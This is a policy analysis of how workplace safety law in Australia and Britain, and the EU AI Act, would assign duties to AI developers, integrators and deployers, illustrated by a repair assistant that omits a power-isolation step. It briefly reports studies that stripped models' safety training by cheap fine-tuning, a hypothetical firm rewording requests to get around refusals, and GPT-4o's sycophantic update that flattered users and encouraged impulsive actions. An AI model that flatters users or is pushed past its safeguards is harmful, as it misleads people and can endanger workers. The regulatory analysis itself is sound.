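A company whose modification exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original model carried systemic risk, though, the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to such models. The Commission argues that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

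Ordinary modifications fall far below this threshold. Suppose a developer trained its model on five trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software firm trains it further on 20,000 repair manuals of 50,000 tokens each, or one billion tokens in total. The Commission notes that the computing power needed is typically proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. Because the model's size has not changed, the firm has used about 0.02% of the original computing power. It would need more than 33 million manuals to reach the threshold of one third.

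The Commission intended this. It acknowledged in the guidelines that few modifications would currently qualify, and its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission may change its approach. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a later FAQ links the obligations to the level of modification and to who has operational control of the result.

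The threshold is a poor test of danger. Lawyers at DLA Piper wrote on the firm's blog, Technology's Legal Edge, that they had seen further training quickly change what published models could do, without an especially large data set. In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed the safety limits of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. They also found that training on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's safety behaviour.

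Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, calls for further guidance, perhaps based on how far a modification alters the model's behaviour or whether it prepares the model for a high-risk use. Such guidance would be much closer to the Australian rule for registered equipment. Small firms would find it harder to apply, because they would have to test their models to find out whether they had become providers. Under the Commission's threshold, most firms can tell at once that they have not.

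A clear line matters less in Australian law, because a new designer does not replace the original one. The software firm that trains the model on its manuals becomes responsible for that change, and the developer remains responsible for the model it supplied. Becoming a designer is also less of a burden for a small firm when the duty adjusts to the risk than when the law requires a fixed list of documents.

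In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI studied the same problem for Britain and the EU. By "downstream developers" they mean anyone who modifies another company's model, including by building tools around it, but not businesses that use a model as it is. They found that a modifier can increase risk, even unintentionally, by making a model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. Modifiers may not know enough about the underlying model to notice the added risk, and the original developer cannot predict every change that other people will make.

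Williams and colleagues compare regulating modifiers, requiring original developers to deal with the risks of modification, and adding no new rules but relying on guidance and a clearer account of existing tort law. Modifiers are numerous and varied, so regulating them directly could be impractical and could stifle innovation. Regulating only the original developers is simpler, but they might respond by restricting what customers may change, and a regulator would have no direct remedy if the developers' safeguards failed. Williams and colleagues recommend publishing voluntary guidance now, requiring original developers to reduce the risks of modification when governments regulate them, and preparing narrow rules for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

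Most of their examples involve severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons, where one modifier out of thousands could do enormous damage. The missing repair step is a different kind of problem, because the software firm does not want to cause it, is best placed to see how its product handles manuals, and has customers who can complain. The argument against placing duties on modifiers is weaker for that kind of risk, particularly if the duty requires only what is reasonably practicable.

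### Published weights and finished products

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't take them back, see how people use them or correct copies that are already in use. Teichmann defends the EU's lighter rules for some open models on this basis. He argues that it is impractical to hold developers to some obligations once they have lost control, and that the burden moves to whoever deploys the model.

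Losing control of a model after publishing it is a weak reason to excuse the developer from a designer's duty. The maker of a press also loses control of it once it leaves the factory, and legislators wrote the upstream duties with such companies in mind. The law therefore concentrates on what the maker did beforehand. A developer controls the training, the testing and the decision to publish. Because it knows that no later correction will reach everyone, it has reason to test more before release than a developer that can fix faults later. In 2023 Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200, which shows how little protection a published model's safeguards may give.

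The Act's wording also suits published weights better, because a firm that downloads a model takes possession of a copy. The present wording is therefore least likely to cover the developers that keep the most control over their models.

The EU exempts developers of some open models from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, charge nothing for the model, and allow anyone to use, change and redistribute it. The Commission lets the developer include proportionate licence terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety. Models with systemic risk do not qualify.

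The exemption rests on the assumption that openness makes up for the missing documents, but a software firm with five staff can't tell from a model's weights that it skips steps. The firm would have to run the tests itself, as would every other firm that downloaded the model. The model Act has no exemption for open models, and it applies to businesses whether or not they seek a profit. It excludes volunteer associations that employ nobody, so a group of hobbyists who published a model would have no duty as a business.

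Some developers sell finished products as well as models. A developer that sells its own assistant for maintenance technicians has plainly designed it for maintenance, and it has no software firm to share the blame with. In Europe, a developer that sells both has the obligations for the model and for the finished system. The purpose of a general chatbot is harder to determine, because its developer controls the whole product but may have no particular workplace in mind. If the repair company gave its technicians a chatbot subscription, it would be doing the software firm's job as well as its own, probably without realising it.

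### Who answers for the missing step

If a court treated the general-purpose model as plant, all three companies in the maintenance example would have duties. The table shows what each would probably have to do if nobody had modified the model, the developer hosted it, and the developer's terms did not mention repairs.

| Company | What it controls | What its duty would probably require |
|---|---|---|
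| Developer | Training, general testing, and which version customers receive | Measure how often the model drops steps from long documents, reduce that as far as is reasonably practicable, and tell customers what remains |
| Software firm (integrator) | The instructions, the manual pages the model receives, and checks on its answers | Test complete procedures, include the manual's safety chapter, and block any list that omits power isolation |
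| Repair company (deployer) | Whether and how technicians use the assistant, and their training and supervision | Require technicians to isolate the power whatever the tablet shows, and act on reports of bad procedures |

If none of them had done these things, a regulator could charge all three. If it could bring only one case, it would probably choose the repair company, whose duty is certain and whose precaution was the cheapest. The software firm's omission is nearly as clear, because every repair procedure for live equipment should begin the same way and a simple check would catch any that did not.

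Now suppose the software firm trained the model further on its 20,000 manuals. It would then be a designer of the changed model as well as the product. Running the same 6,000 procedures through both versions would show what the change did. If the original omitted the isolation step three times and the new version omitted it 30 times, most of the danger came from the firm's training, and the firm should have run that comparison before selling the product. The developer would still be responsible for the original rate. It would also be responsible for its training service if the work took place on its servers and its own tests showed that such training often made the model less safe. The Commission's position complicates this, because it treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified a model, and here the developer has kept them.

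Banning a use shifts responsibility to the software firm only if the developer acts on the ban. Suppose the developer's terms prohibit using the model to guide work on live electrical equipment, the model refuses such requests, and the firm gets around the refusals by rewording them. Nearly all of the developer's responsibility then passes to the firm, because the developer excluded the use and took practical steps to prevent it. If the developer instead left the ban in its terms while its sales staff helped the firm set up the assistant, the ban would shift very little responsibility.

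The case is harder when a developer bans the use of its model for repairs, does not promote that use, and ignores records showing thousands of repair questions a day. An Australian court might find that guiding such repairs was not a designed purpose under section 22, so the prosecutor would have to rely on section 19(2). In Britain, the records would make the risk foreseeable, and the ban would count only as advice from the developer. The ban would not excuse the repair company in either country, and the company may never have seen the developer's terms.

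An unannounced update can also move responsibility towards the developer. Suppose the software firm tested the assistant thoroughly in February, but in March the developer replaced the model with a version that dropped more steps. Safe Work Australia tells businesses to review their safety measures before a change, such as a software update, that is likely to bring new risks. Neither the firm nor the repair company could do that before an update it did not know about. The firm would still have some responsibility if its product had no automatic check, since it knew that hosted models change.

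The developer's position changes most when it knows of a fault. If its records showed that the model often dropped steps from documents longer than 40 pages, the developer could no longer argue that the risk was hard to discover. It would have to fix the fault if it reasonably could, and doing nothing could expose it to a Category 1 charge for recklessness.

Telling the software firm about the fault would increase the firm's responsibility without ending the developer's. The firm would then have to split long manuals into shorter sections or add its check, and stop selling the product until it had done one or the other. The same applies to the repair company. If a technician had told her manager a week before the accident that the assistant had left out the isolation step, the company should have warned everyone that day and stopped using the assistant for electrical work.

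## What developers would have to tell the businesses that use their models

If the developer tells the software firm that its model leaves out steps from long documents, the firm can build a check for missing steps. Safety law in both Australia and Britain makes giving such information a separate duty, so a company that sells a well-made machine without adequate instructions can still commit an offence.

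### Purposes, tests and conditions

Under section 22(4) of the model Act, a designer must give adequate information about three things to each person who receives the design in order to carry it out:

- each purpose of the plant;
- the results of the calculations, analysis, testing and examination that the designer needed to do for safety;
- any conditions necessary for people to use the plant for those purposes, or do related work such as cleaning it, without risk.

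Unlike most of the Act, this subsection has no exception for what isn't reasonably practicable. It covers safety tests, so scores that developers publish to attract customers would count only if they revealed something about risk. A developer that had run no safety tests would have nothing to hand over, but it would probably have breached the separate duty to test.

For the maintenance assistant, adequate information could fit in a paragraph. The developer might state that it designed the model to condense technical documents, that the model left out power isolation in three of 6,000 test procedures, and that most omissions came from documents longer than 40 pages. It could advise customers to split longer documents and check that each procedure begins with isolation. A general statement that AI can make mistakes would not give the software firm any of this information.

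Under section 22(5), a designer must also, on request and so far as is reasonably practicable, give current information on the same three matters to anyone who uses the plant or does related work on it. The repair company could therefore ask the developer for this information, but it may not know who the developer is, because software firms don't always reveal whose model they use.

Section 6 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the maker of an article, such as a press, to tell customers what it is for and the conditions for using it safely, but does not expressly require the maker to share test results. The maker of a substance, such as paint, must share relevant test results with customers.

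British law requires more of suppliers after the sale. Once a serious risk becomes known, a supplier must, within reason, send its customers revised information. The Australian Act has no equivalent duty, and customers are entitled to current information only if they ask for it. But a developer there that kept quiet about a dangerous fault could still breach its general duty to make the product safe.

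### Passing information down and sending hazards back

Safe Work Australia's *Model Work Health and Safety Regulations* (2024) require the designer of plant to tell the manufacturer what hazards the designer has identified, what tests or inspections the plant needs, what skills its operators need, and what to do in an emergency if the plant malfunctions. The manufacturer must take all reasonable steps to obtain this information and must pass it to its customers. Importers and suppliers have similar duties.

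The regulations require the manufacturer to pass on purposes, conditions and hazards, but not the test results that the designer supplied under section 22(4). The repair company would have to request those from the developer.

A business in control of plant has its own duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that people use it only for its designed purpose, unless a competent person has assessed the new use and the business has determined that the new use adds no risk. A repair company can't follow that rule for a model if the developer has never said what the model is for.

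Manufacturers also have to report problems to the designer. If a manufacturer finds a hazard in the design that the designer has not controlled, it must keep the hazard out of the equipment, notify the designer in writing as soon as practicable, and take all reasonable steps to consult the designer about changing the design. The designer must then either revise its information to deal with the risk or reply in writing that it thinks no revision is necessary. The manufacturer must not make the equipment until the designer has done one or the other. If the manufacturer cannot reach the designer, it may go ahead once it has eliminated the risk, or minimised it so far as is reasonably practicable.

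If the software firm tested its assistant before launch and found a procedure with no isolation step, an AI version of this rule would require the firm to write to the developer and hold back the product. The developer would have to answer. At present, a small firm may get no useful answer.

The rule would need changes to work for AI. It applies to hazards that a manufacturer finds while making the plant, so it would not cover a fault that the repair company's technicians noticed a year later. It doesn't require the designer to tell its other customers, who may have the same problem. It also sets no deadline for the designer's reply, so a firm with five staff could be unable to sell anything while it waited for an answer from a developer with thousands of customers. A sensible version would let the firm launch once its own check reliably caught the fault, and would require the developer to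 tell everyone affected about a confirmed fault.

A developer could also avoid the rule by giving a vague warning. The rule applies only where the designer "has not provided a control measure", and a developer might claim that its standard advice to check every answer counts as one. A code of practice would need to make clear that such advice does not count.

### What developers publish now

Most large developers already release a system card or model card with each new model, describing what they tested and what risks they found. These documents can be long, and they usually focus on severe misuse, dangerous capabilities and how the model responds to harmful requests. A firm building a maintenance assistant would learn more from a page on how accurately the model summarizes manuals.

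Developers also publish usage policies, technical guides for programmers and change logs. The usage policies contain little guidance on how to do permitted work safely.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the most thorough comparison of these disclosures. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover what went into the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers wrote the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then dispute the results.

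The average transparency score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall looks worse than it was, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and the researchers made several stricter. But some companies did withdraw information they had previously published. Companies were also less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 30% of the companies the project contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

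Companies scored particularly low on what happens after release. They earned 25% of the available points for usage data and 29% for impact, which covers who uses the model, in which products, and with what benefits. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model. This matters for a safety duty because a developer that doesn't know what customers do with its model cannot give them good advice about risks. IBM and Writer, which mainly sell to businesses, told the researchers that they lacked important information from the companies using their models. A feedback rule would give them some of that information.

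The results on risk were not much better. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Three showed how well their safety measures worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help to sell a model, while reporting risks could invite lawsuits. A legal duty to report would change that incentive, because not reporting would also carry legal risk.

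Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including the top three scorers, were much more open than the rest, perhaps partly because firms that build products on a model take on some of its risk and ask more questions. A critic of the duty could argue that customers can therefore get the information without a criminal law. But Amazon, which the index also places in this group, scored 39, and one company declined to take part, saying that this sort of transparency did not suit a business selling to enterprises. The index also covers only public information, so it may miss what large customers learn under confidentiality agreements. A five-person software firm is unlikely to get such an agreement.

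### What the European rules require

The EU has made disclosure mandatory. The European Commission's *Recital 101*, part of the AI Act's preamble, explains that integrators need to understand a model well both to build it into products and to meet their own legal obligations. Article 53 therefore requires two sets of documents. In the text reproduced by Better Regulation, the first covers how the developer trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. The developer must give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. The second goes to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems.

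The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second set, including the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it suits, its acceptable-use policies, its input and output formats, and some information about its training data. The set must also give the integrator enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. However, the annex does not list test results, and the maximum input size it requires is a poor substitute. The software firm can learn from that figure how long a manual the model will accept, but not how long a manual it can condense without losing steps.

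The Transparency chapter of a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July, puts most of this into one form. The form marks which entries are for regulators and which are for integrators. Companies that sign the code also agree to answer integrators' requests for further information they need, normally within 14 days. This is quite close to section 22(5) of the Australian Act, but a repair company using a finished product is not an integrator, so it cannot use the procedure.

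The table compares the items that safety law requires with what developers publish and what the EU requires.

| Item in safety law | Do developers publish it now? | Do the EU rules require it? | Who is entitled to it in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Partly, and often in very broad terms | Yes, as intended tasks | Integrators and regulators |
| Safety test results | Partly; 4 of 13 companies published risk tests at release | Yes | Regulators, on request; integrators only as far as they need them to understand the model's limits |
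| Conditions of safe use | Partly, in guides for programmers | Partly, through the rule on capabilities and limitations | Integrators |
| Operators' skills and emergency procedures | Rarely | No | Nobody |
| Current information on request | At the developer's discretion | Yes | Integrators and regulators |
| Revised information when a serious risk emerges | Partly; all 13 companies publish change logs, which are not warnings | Partly; developers must keep documents up to date | Integrators and regulators |
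| Written reply to a reported hazard | At the developer's discretion | No | Nobody |

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, so the duties' effect is still hard to judge. Companies that signed the code scored about 11 points higher on the transparency index than those that did not, but Wan and colleagues think the code was too new to have caused the difference. One of the index's leaders also helped write the code.

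### When the product changes after purchase

A developer can change a hosted model overnight, whereas a press stays the same until somebody modifies it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

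OpenAI explained the failure fairly frankly in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Results on its standard tests were good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The company didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had said too little.

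OpenAI was worried mainly about users' mental health, because the model had been reinforcing negative emotions and encouraging impulsive actions. The same fault could injure someone at work if, for example, a technician suggested that a two-minute job didn't need the power off and the model agreed with her.

If the upstream duties had covered ChatGPT, the British rule on revised information would probably have required nothing on 25 April, because it applies only once a serious risk becomes known, and a few testers' unease would hardly count as knowledge. By 28 April OpenAI knew much more. If the fault posed a serious risk to people at work, OpenAI would then have had to take the necessary steps to inform the businesses it supplied. An adequate notice would have given the dates of the faulty version, described the fault in plain words, and told businesses to recheck any safety advice the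 model had given their staff in that period. Withdrawing the update would not have been enough, because staff might still be following a bad procedure they had printed out.

In Australia, a regulator could argue that the update was a redesign, and that OpenAI therefore had to test the new version for safety and supply new information about it. But OpenAI would have had to provide this information automatically only to those who received the design in order to carry it out. A business that just subscribed to ChatGPT would have had to ask for it, and had no reason to ask about an unannounced change.

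Neither law therefore gives a business what it most needs, which is warning before a significant change. OpenAI let firms that built products through its programming interface choose a dated version of GPT-4o that stayed the same, and test a newer one before switching. Six of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. A code of practice could build on OpenAI's approach by requiring developers to give notice of material changes and keep the old version available long enough for customers to test the new one. It would need an exception for urgent repairs, so that developers could fix dangerous faults without delay.

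### Whether safety information works

Disclosure is useful only if the information is accurate and people understand it. The chemical industry has decades of experience with disclosure, because suppliers must send business customers a safety data sheet for each hazardous product, describing its dangers, first aid measures and the protective equipment to use.

Kolp, Williams and Burtan (1995), in *Assessment of the Accuracy of Material Safety Data Sheets*, had experts check 150 American sheets. The experts judged the information on health effects accurate in 37% of the sheets, on first aid in 76%, and on protective equipment and exposure limits in 47% each. Only 11% of the sheets were accurate on all four.

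The sheets often left out known hazards. Paul and Kurtz (1994) examined 678 sheets for lead and for a group of solvents, ethylene glycol ethers, both of which can damage reproductive health. Of these sheets, 421 (62%) did not mention the reproductive risk. The suppliers could have included it without doing new research, because the evidence was already public. The software firm could have a similar problem if a developer knows about a fault from published tests but leaves it out of the system card.

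People also struggled to understand the sheets. In 1993 Kolp, Sattler and colleagues tested about 90 unionised factory workers in Maryland, who understood roughly 60% of the health and safety information. Nicol and colleagues (2008) reviewed the research on the sheets' accuracy, comprehension and use, and found serious problems with all three.

Much of this evidence predates 2012, when American regulators adopted a standard layout for the sheets. A standard layout makes information easier to find but not more accurate. The studies also measured documents and readers, not injuries, so they don't show how many accidents the sheets prevented. For AI, they are a good reason for regulators to check a sample of developers' documents against the developers' test records.

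Even an accurate warning is weak protection, because it works only if everyone in the chain acts on it every time. Suppose 70% of software firms read a developer's warning about missing steps, half of those pass it on clearly, and 60% of the technicians who receive it understand and remember it. The warning then gets through to 21% of technicians, and some of them will still overlook it on a busy day. If the developer fixes the fault, all technicians benefit without reading anything.

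Safety law puts instructions and training near the bottom of its ranking of safety measures. Safe Work Australia's regulations apply the same idea to machine guards. Where people don't need to reach the dangerous part, a designer that uses a guard must make it a permanently fixed barrier. Where they do need to, the barrier must have an interlock that keeps them out at dangerous times. If neither is reasonably practicable, the designer may use a barrier that people can remove only with tools, and failing that, sensors that detect a person in the danger area. A warning sign is not one of the options. Safe Work Australia also advises more generally that the best time to eliminate hazards is during design.

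The information duty is still worth having because the software firm usually reads the developer's warning before the technician does. The firm can respond by changing its design, either splitting long manuals or blocking any procedure without an isolation step. In the calculation above, that would protect the customers of up to 70% of firms instead of 21% of technicians. The most valuable information a developer can provide is therefore detailed evidence about faults, written for the people who can correct them, and advice to end users matters less.

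### Trade secrets and attackers

Developers object that detailed disclosure would help their competitors and people who want to misuse their models. The EU partly accepts this objection, since Article 53 requires documentation for integrators but protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Section 22 of the Australian Act has no such exception.

The objection is strong for some kinds of information. A rival could learn a lot from a full account of a developer's training data and methods, and an attacker could use a list of the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. But the upstream duty covers purposes, safety test results and conditions of use. It is hard to see how a criminal would benefit from knowing that a model omits a step in one of every 2,000 repair procedures. A competitor might use that figure in its advertising, which would embarrass the developer but not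 reveal how it built the model.

United States chemical law similarly lets a manufacturer keep a product's exact ingredients secret but requires it to disclose the hazards and to reveal the ingredients to a doctor or nurse treating someone in an emergency. A developer could likewise describe a fault and how to avoid it while keeping its training methods secret. The software firm needs to know if further training tends to weaken a model's safeguards, but it doesn't need the examples that weaken them most.

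The transparency index gives some support to this reply. Eight of the 13 companies publicly describe how they protect their models' weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which have cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe that companies can disclose this much with "minimal, if any, loss to security", but that is their judgment, and nobody knows how much attackers have learned from published documents. IBM's score of 95 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies with the most to lose have not tried being as open. The developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power disclosed the least about how much they used.

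Confidential disclosure would solve some of the remaining problems. Developers could give regulators the full test records, tell integrators about the faults that affect their products, and publish a summary. But a document sent to thousands of firms is hard to keep secret, so anything a developer sends to all its integrators should be information it could tolerate becoming public. Someone independent also has to check the public summary against the fuller record, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

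## How upstream duties have been enforced

Equipment makers and suppliers in Britain have had criminal duties under the 1974 Act for about half a century, and Australian states had similar duties well before the model Act. Enforcement counts suggest that regulators have rarely used these duties, so this record gives a government little reason to expect that regulators would often use a similar duty on AI developers.

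### How many prosecutions there have been

In 1984 John Gummer, an employment minister, gave Parliament figures on the charges that HSE's factory inspectorate brought under Britain's 1974 Act from 1975 to 1983. These made up most of the prosecutions under the Act in that period. Companies and other employers faced 3,047 charges, of which 134 (4.4%) were under section 6, the duty on designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers. Courts convicted on 83% of the section 6 charges, compared with 88% of the charges under section 2, the employer's duty to its own staff. The section 6 cases that inspectors chose to bring were therefore only slightly harder to win.

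From 1977 to 1980 the inspectorate brought between 26 and 29 of these charges a year, about 7% of its total. Over the next three years it brought nine, less than 1%. In his answer, Gummer gave no reason for the fall. The figures also predate the 1987 amendment that widened section 6.

New South Wales provides a more recent sample. SafeWork NSW's *Prosecutions*, which summarises the regulator's convictions and gives the section behind each charge, has 186 entries up to September 2025, two of them for breaches of the upstream duties. The regulator's pages for the following months, *October 2025* (2025) and *December2025* (2025), add 14 entries, one of them upstream. None of the three upstream entries, out of 200 in total, was against a designer, manufacturer or importer.

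| Sample | What it counts | Total | Upstream | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's factory inspectorate, 1975–83 | Charges against companies and other employers | 3,047 | 134 | 4.4% |
| SafeWork NSW, April 2019 to December 2025, without November 2025 | Entries in the list of convictions | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |

The two rows are not strictly comparable. The British figures count charges, and one case can include several. The Australian list includes only convictions and drops them once they are legally "spent", so the early years are incomplete. The Australian sample also covers only one state, and practice may differ in Queensland, Victoria or New Zealand.

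A count by section also misses some cases against equipment companies, because prosecutors can charge them under other sections. In March 2025 a court fined Jungheinrich Australia, part of a group that makes forklifts, $150,000 after a forklift moved and pinned and killed the worker who had just got off it. The charge was under section 19(2), the general duty not to put other people at risk.

Safety Solutions' *Manufacturer fined after 200 kg gate falls on mother and three children* (2026) describes another case. The court fined the sole director of the company that had made, supplied and installed the gate $50,000 for failing to exercise due diligence as an officer. SafeWork NSW had already secured a $180,000 fine against a company that controlled the workplace. Adding cases like these would raise the upstream share, but upstream prosecutions would probably still be uncommon.

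### Suppliers who were convicted

Allcott Hire, which rents out building equipment, agreed in 2022 to supply parts for mobile scaffold towers at a two-storey house site. It had a list of the minimum parts for a safe tower. Health and Safety Handbook's *Scaffolding supplier failure left workers at risk on a building site* explains that the branch manager had no training in using the list, and nobody at the firm checked it on the day of dispatch. The delivery had too few ladders, trapdoors, stabilisers and toe boards (which run along the edges of a platform) to build a compliant tower.

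The builder asked for more parts and later used them to put up the scaffolding. Allcott was still liable, because the offence took place on the day it sent out the incomplete order, and a Category 3 charge requires no proof that anyone was in serious danger. Allcott pleaded guilty, and in December 2025 the Industrial Court of New South Wales fined it $90,000 and ordered it to pay the prosecutor's costs.

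This is a useful precedent for anyone who wants regulators to act before an accident. But the breach was unusually easy to identify, because an inspector could compare the delivery with the supplier's own list, the manufacturers' instructions and the Australian Standards. An AI developer has no equivalent list of what a safe model must include.

In a more typical case, the accident came first. In August 2020 a production worker was trying to remove material from the back of a meat-slicing machine when the blade came down and cut off parts of two of her fingers. SafeWork NSW brought cases against four defendants, and the District Court fined all of them on the same day in December 2023:

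- B & E Foods, $375,000 for breaching the primary duty;
- NL Workforce Solutions, $262,500 for breaching the primary duty;
- E & J International, $262,500 for breaching the supplier's duty;
- Xu Chun Dong, $37,500 for failing in an officer's duty of due diligence.

The supplier was fined as much as one of the businesses that owed the worker the primary duty, and 70% as much as the other. Fines also depend on factors such as guilty pleas and a defendant's means, but the court evidently did not treat the supplier's part as a technicality. The case also shows that a regulator can use the Act's overlapping duties as intended, by charging several businesses over one machine.

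The third upstream conviction in the sample came from the collapse of formwork, the temporary structure that holds wet concrete, at Gosford in 2019. The collapse exposed several workers to a risk of death or serious injury. The court fined Akkari Group $281,250 for breaching section 26, the installer's duty, and the same amount for breaching the primary duty. Akkari was working on site, so its position was closer to an employer's than to a distant manufacturer's.

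Prosecutors have also charged the department store Myer and a supplier of warehouse robots over the death of a 27-year-old man, according to a news item listed alongside Safety Solutions' *Forklift incident leads to combined $249,600 company and director fine*. The case could be relevant to AI if the court has to consider how software controlled the robots, but the charges alone do not establish what duty the supplier had.

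### A designer's conviction and two failed prosecutions

Cases against designers are harder to find. One of the best known in Britain followed the collapse of a passenger walkway at the port of Ramsgate in September 1994, which killed six people and seriously injured seven. A weld in one of the walkway's supports failed after a few months of use, and the investigation found serious errors in the design.

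In 1997 the court fined the Swedish firm that had built the walkway £750,000 and the associated firm that had designed it £250,000. It also fined Lloyd's Register, which had certified the walkway, £500,000, and the port £200,000. The Swedish firms never paid, because Britain had no means of collecting the fines in Sweden. The victims were ferry passengers, so the case concerned public safety and not section 6, which protects people at work. The case still shows that a British court will convict a foreign designer, and that a conviction may achieve little if the designer has no assets in Britain.

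Two prosecutions of equipment suppliers in Victoria, Australia, failed, one in 1986 (*Herless v Barnes*) and one against Chem-Mak in 1999. *A Responsive, Contextual and Networked Approach to Enforcing Safe Design of Plant* (Bluff 2004) attributes the failures to the courts' reading of the phrase "when properly used". Victoria's law required plant to be safe only when properly used, and it did not count a use as proper if the user had disregarded relevant advice. A supplier could therefore sell a dangerous machine, tell customers how to avoid the danger, and have a defence when somebody made a mistake.

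Courts elsewhere read the same words differently. In a 2001 case about a woodchipper from Arbor Products, the New South Wales Industrial Relations Commission held on appeal that a supplier had to make the machine inherently safe before it could argue about proper use. The supplier could not rely on a manual or on training the customer's staff. Later decisions in New South Wales and Western Australia followed this approach.

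The model Act omits the phrase "when properly used", so a developer could not rely on the Victorian defence simply by telling users to check every answer. But *Slivak v Lurgi*, the High Court decision on the filter tower, still limits how far a designer must allow for other people departing from the design. Whether a technician who fails to check an answer has departed from the design would depend on what the developer had told people to expect.

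### Why inspectors rarely look upstream

In 2004 Bluff interviewed regulators' staff and manufacturers in Victoria and South Australia. She found that regulators seldom prosecuted upstream companies or sent them improvement or prohibition notices. One reason was that investigations usually began with a death or serious injury. By then the machine might be many years old, the evidence about its design might be gone, and an earlier law might have applied when it was made. Inspectors also concentrated on the workplace they were inspecting. When regulators did prosecute under an upstream duty, the defendant was sometimes an employer that had built or altered its own machine.

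State borders were another obstacle to enforcement. In some states, a regulator could not act against a manufacturer based in another state, even if its unsafe machine had injured someone locally. The regulator could pursue only the local supplier or the employer that bought the machine.

Notices also raised practical problems. A manufacturer that receives an improvement notice may have sold the same faulty machine to hundreds of customers, and the inspector would need a list of them to check whether it had complied. The remedy might also need months of research, and some inspectors preferred to negotiate with a company that seemed willing. Prohibition notices were awkward because they required an immediate risk, which usually arises where people use a machine, not where someone designs it. Bluff also pointed out that inspectors could not order a recall, although consumer law allowed recalls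 of unsafe consumer goods. She suggested giving safety regulators a similar power, as well as the power to stop a company supplying dangerous plant.

Bluff wrote this seven years before the first states adopted the model Act, and some of it is out of date. For example, the Act's usual two-year limit on starting a prosecution now runs from when the regulator learns of the offence, so the age of a machine matters less. But enforcement still tends to start with accidents. In the second half of 2025, SafeWork NSW completed 79 investigations of deaths, serious injuries or illnesses and dangerous incidents, and sent 52 on to prosecution, according to Safety Solutions' *SafeWork NSW publishes first half-yearly report as a standalone regulator* (2026). The public can ask the regulator to prosecute a Category 1 or 2 offence, but only between six and 18 months after the incident.

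In its March 2026 summary of consultation for the Best Practice Review, Safe Work Australia reported that both unions and industry saw enforcement as opaque and often selective. Small business representatives thought regulators targeted small firms because they were easier to prosecute. Unions said regulators were reluctant to prosecute government bodies and pursued only a limited range of offences. These are the opinions of interested groups, and the two sides disagreed about whether regulators should put more effort into education or enforcement. The New South Wales sample does support the unions' complaint about the limited range of offences, since the great majority of its entries involve the primary duty or procedural offences.

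One regulator told the review that prosecuting over a risk before it has harmed anyone deters other businesses and makes work safer, but that evidence for such cases is hard to gather.

The New South Wales list suggests that enforcement before an injury depends on the kind of risk. Inspectors secured convictions where no one had been injured, mostly on building sites. In one case they saw three workers on a pitched tiled roof without adequate protection from falling, and the court fined the company $2,500. An unprotected roof edge is easy to see and photograph, but to find an unsafe design, an inspector may need the drawings, the test records and an engineer to interpret them. Safe Work Australia also reported calls for inspectors with more industry-specific expertise, and some regulators said a lack of resources limited their proactive work.

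### Bluff's study of machinery manufacturers

A regulator could have few upstream cases because most companies do what the law requires. Bluff later tested this explanation in *Safety in machinery design and construction*, a qualitative study of 66 Australian firms that designed and built machinery for local and foreign markets. She assessed how well each firm recognised the hazards in its machines, how it controlled the risks, and what safety information it gave customers. The law requires roughly these things of a designer or manufacturer.

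*Time to reassess our approaches to machinery safety* (2015), SafetyAtWorkBlog's review of Bluff's book on the research, quotes her finding that only "a small proportion" of firms had recognised hazards comprehensively, relied mainly on making the machine itself safe, and provided substantial, good-quality information. The rest had either failed to make sure their machinery was safe or had not told customers effectively about its dangers.

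Bluff found that Australian and European rules were relatively minor sources of safety knowledge for the firms, as were specialist fields such as ergonomics and safety engineering. People in the firms learned mainly by designing and building machines and by dealing with others in the process. Their backgrounds shaped how they interpreted what they learned, and the key decision makers ranged from professionals to tradespeople. Many of the firms had little or no contact with safety inspectors.

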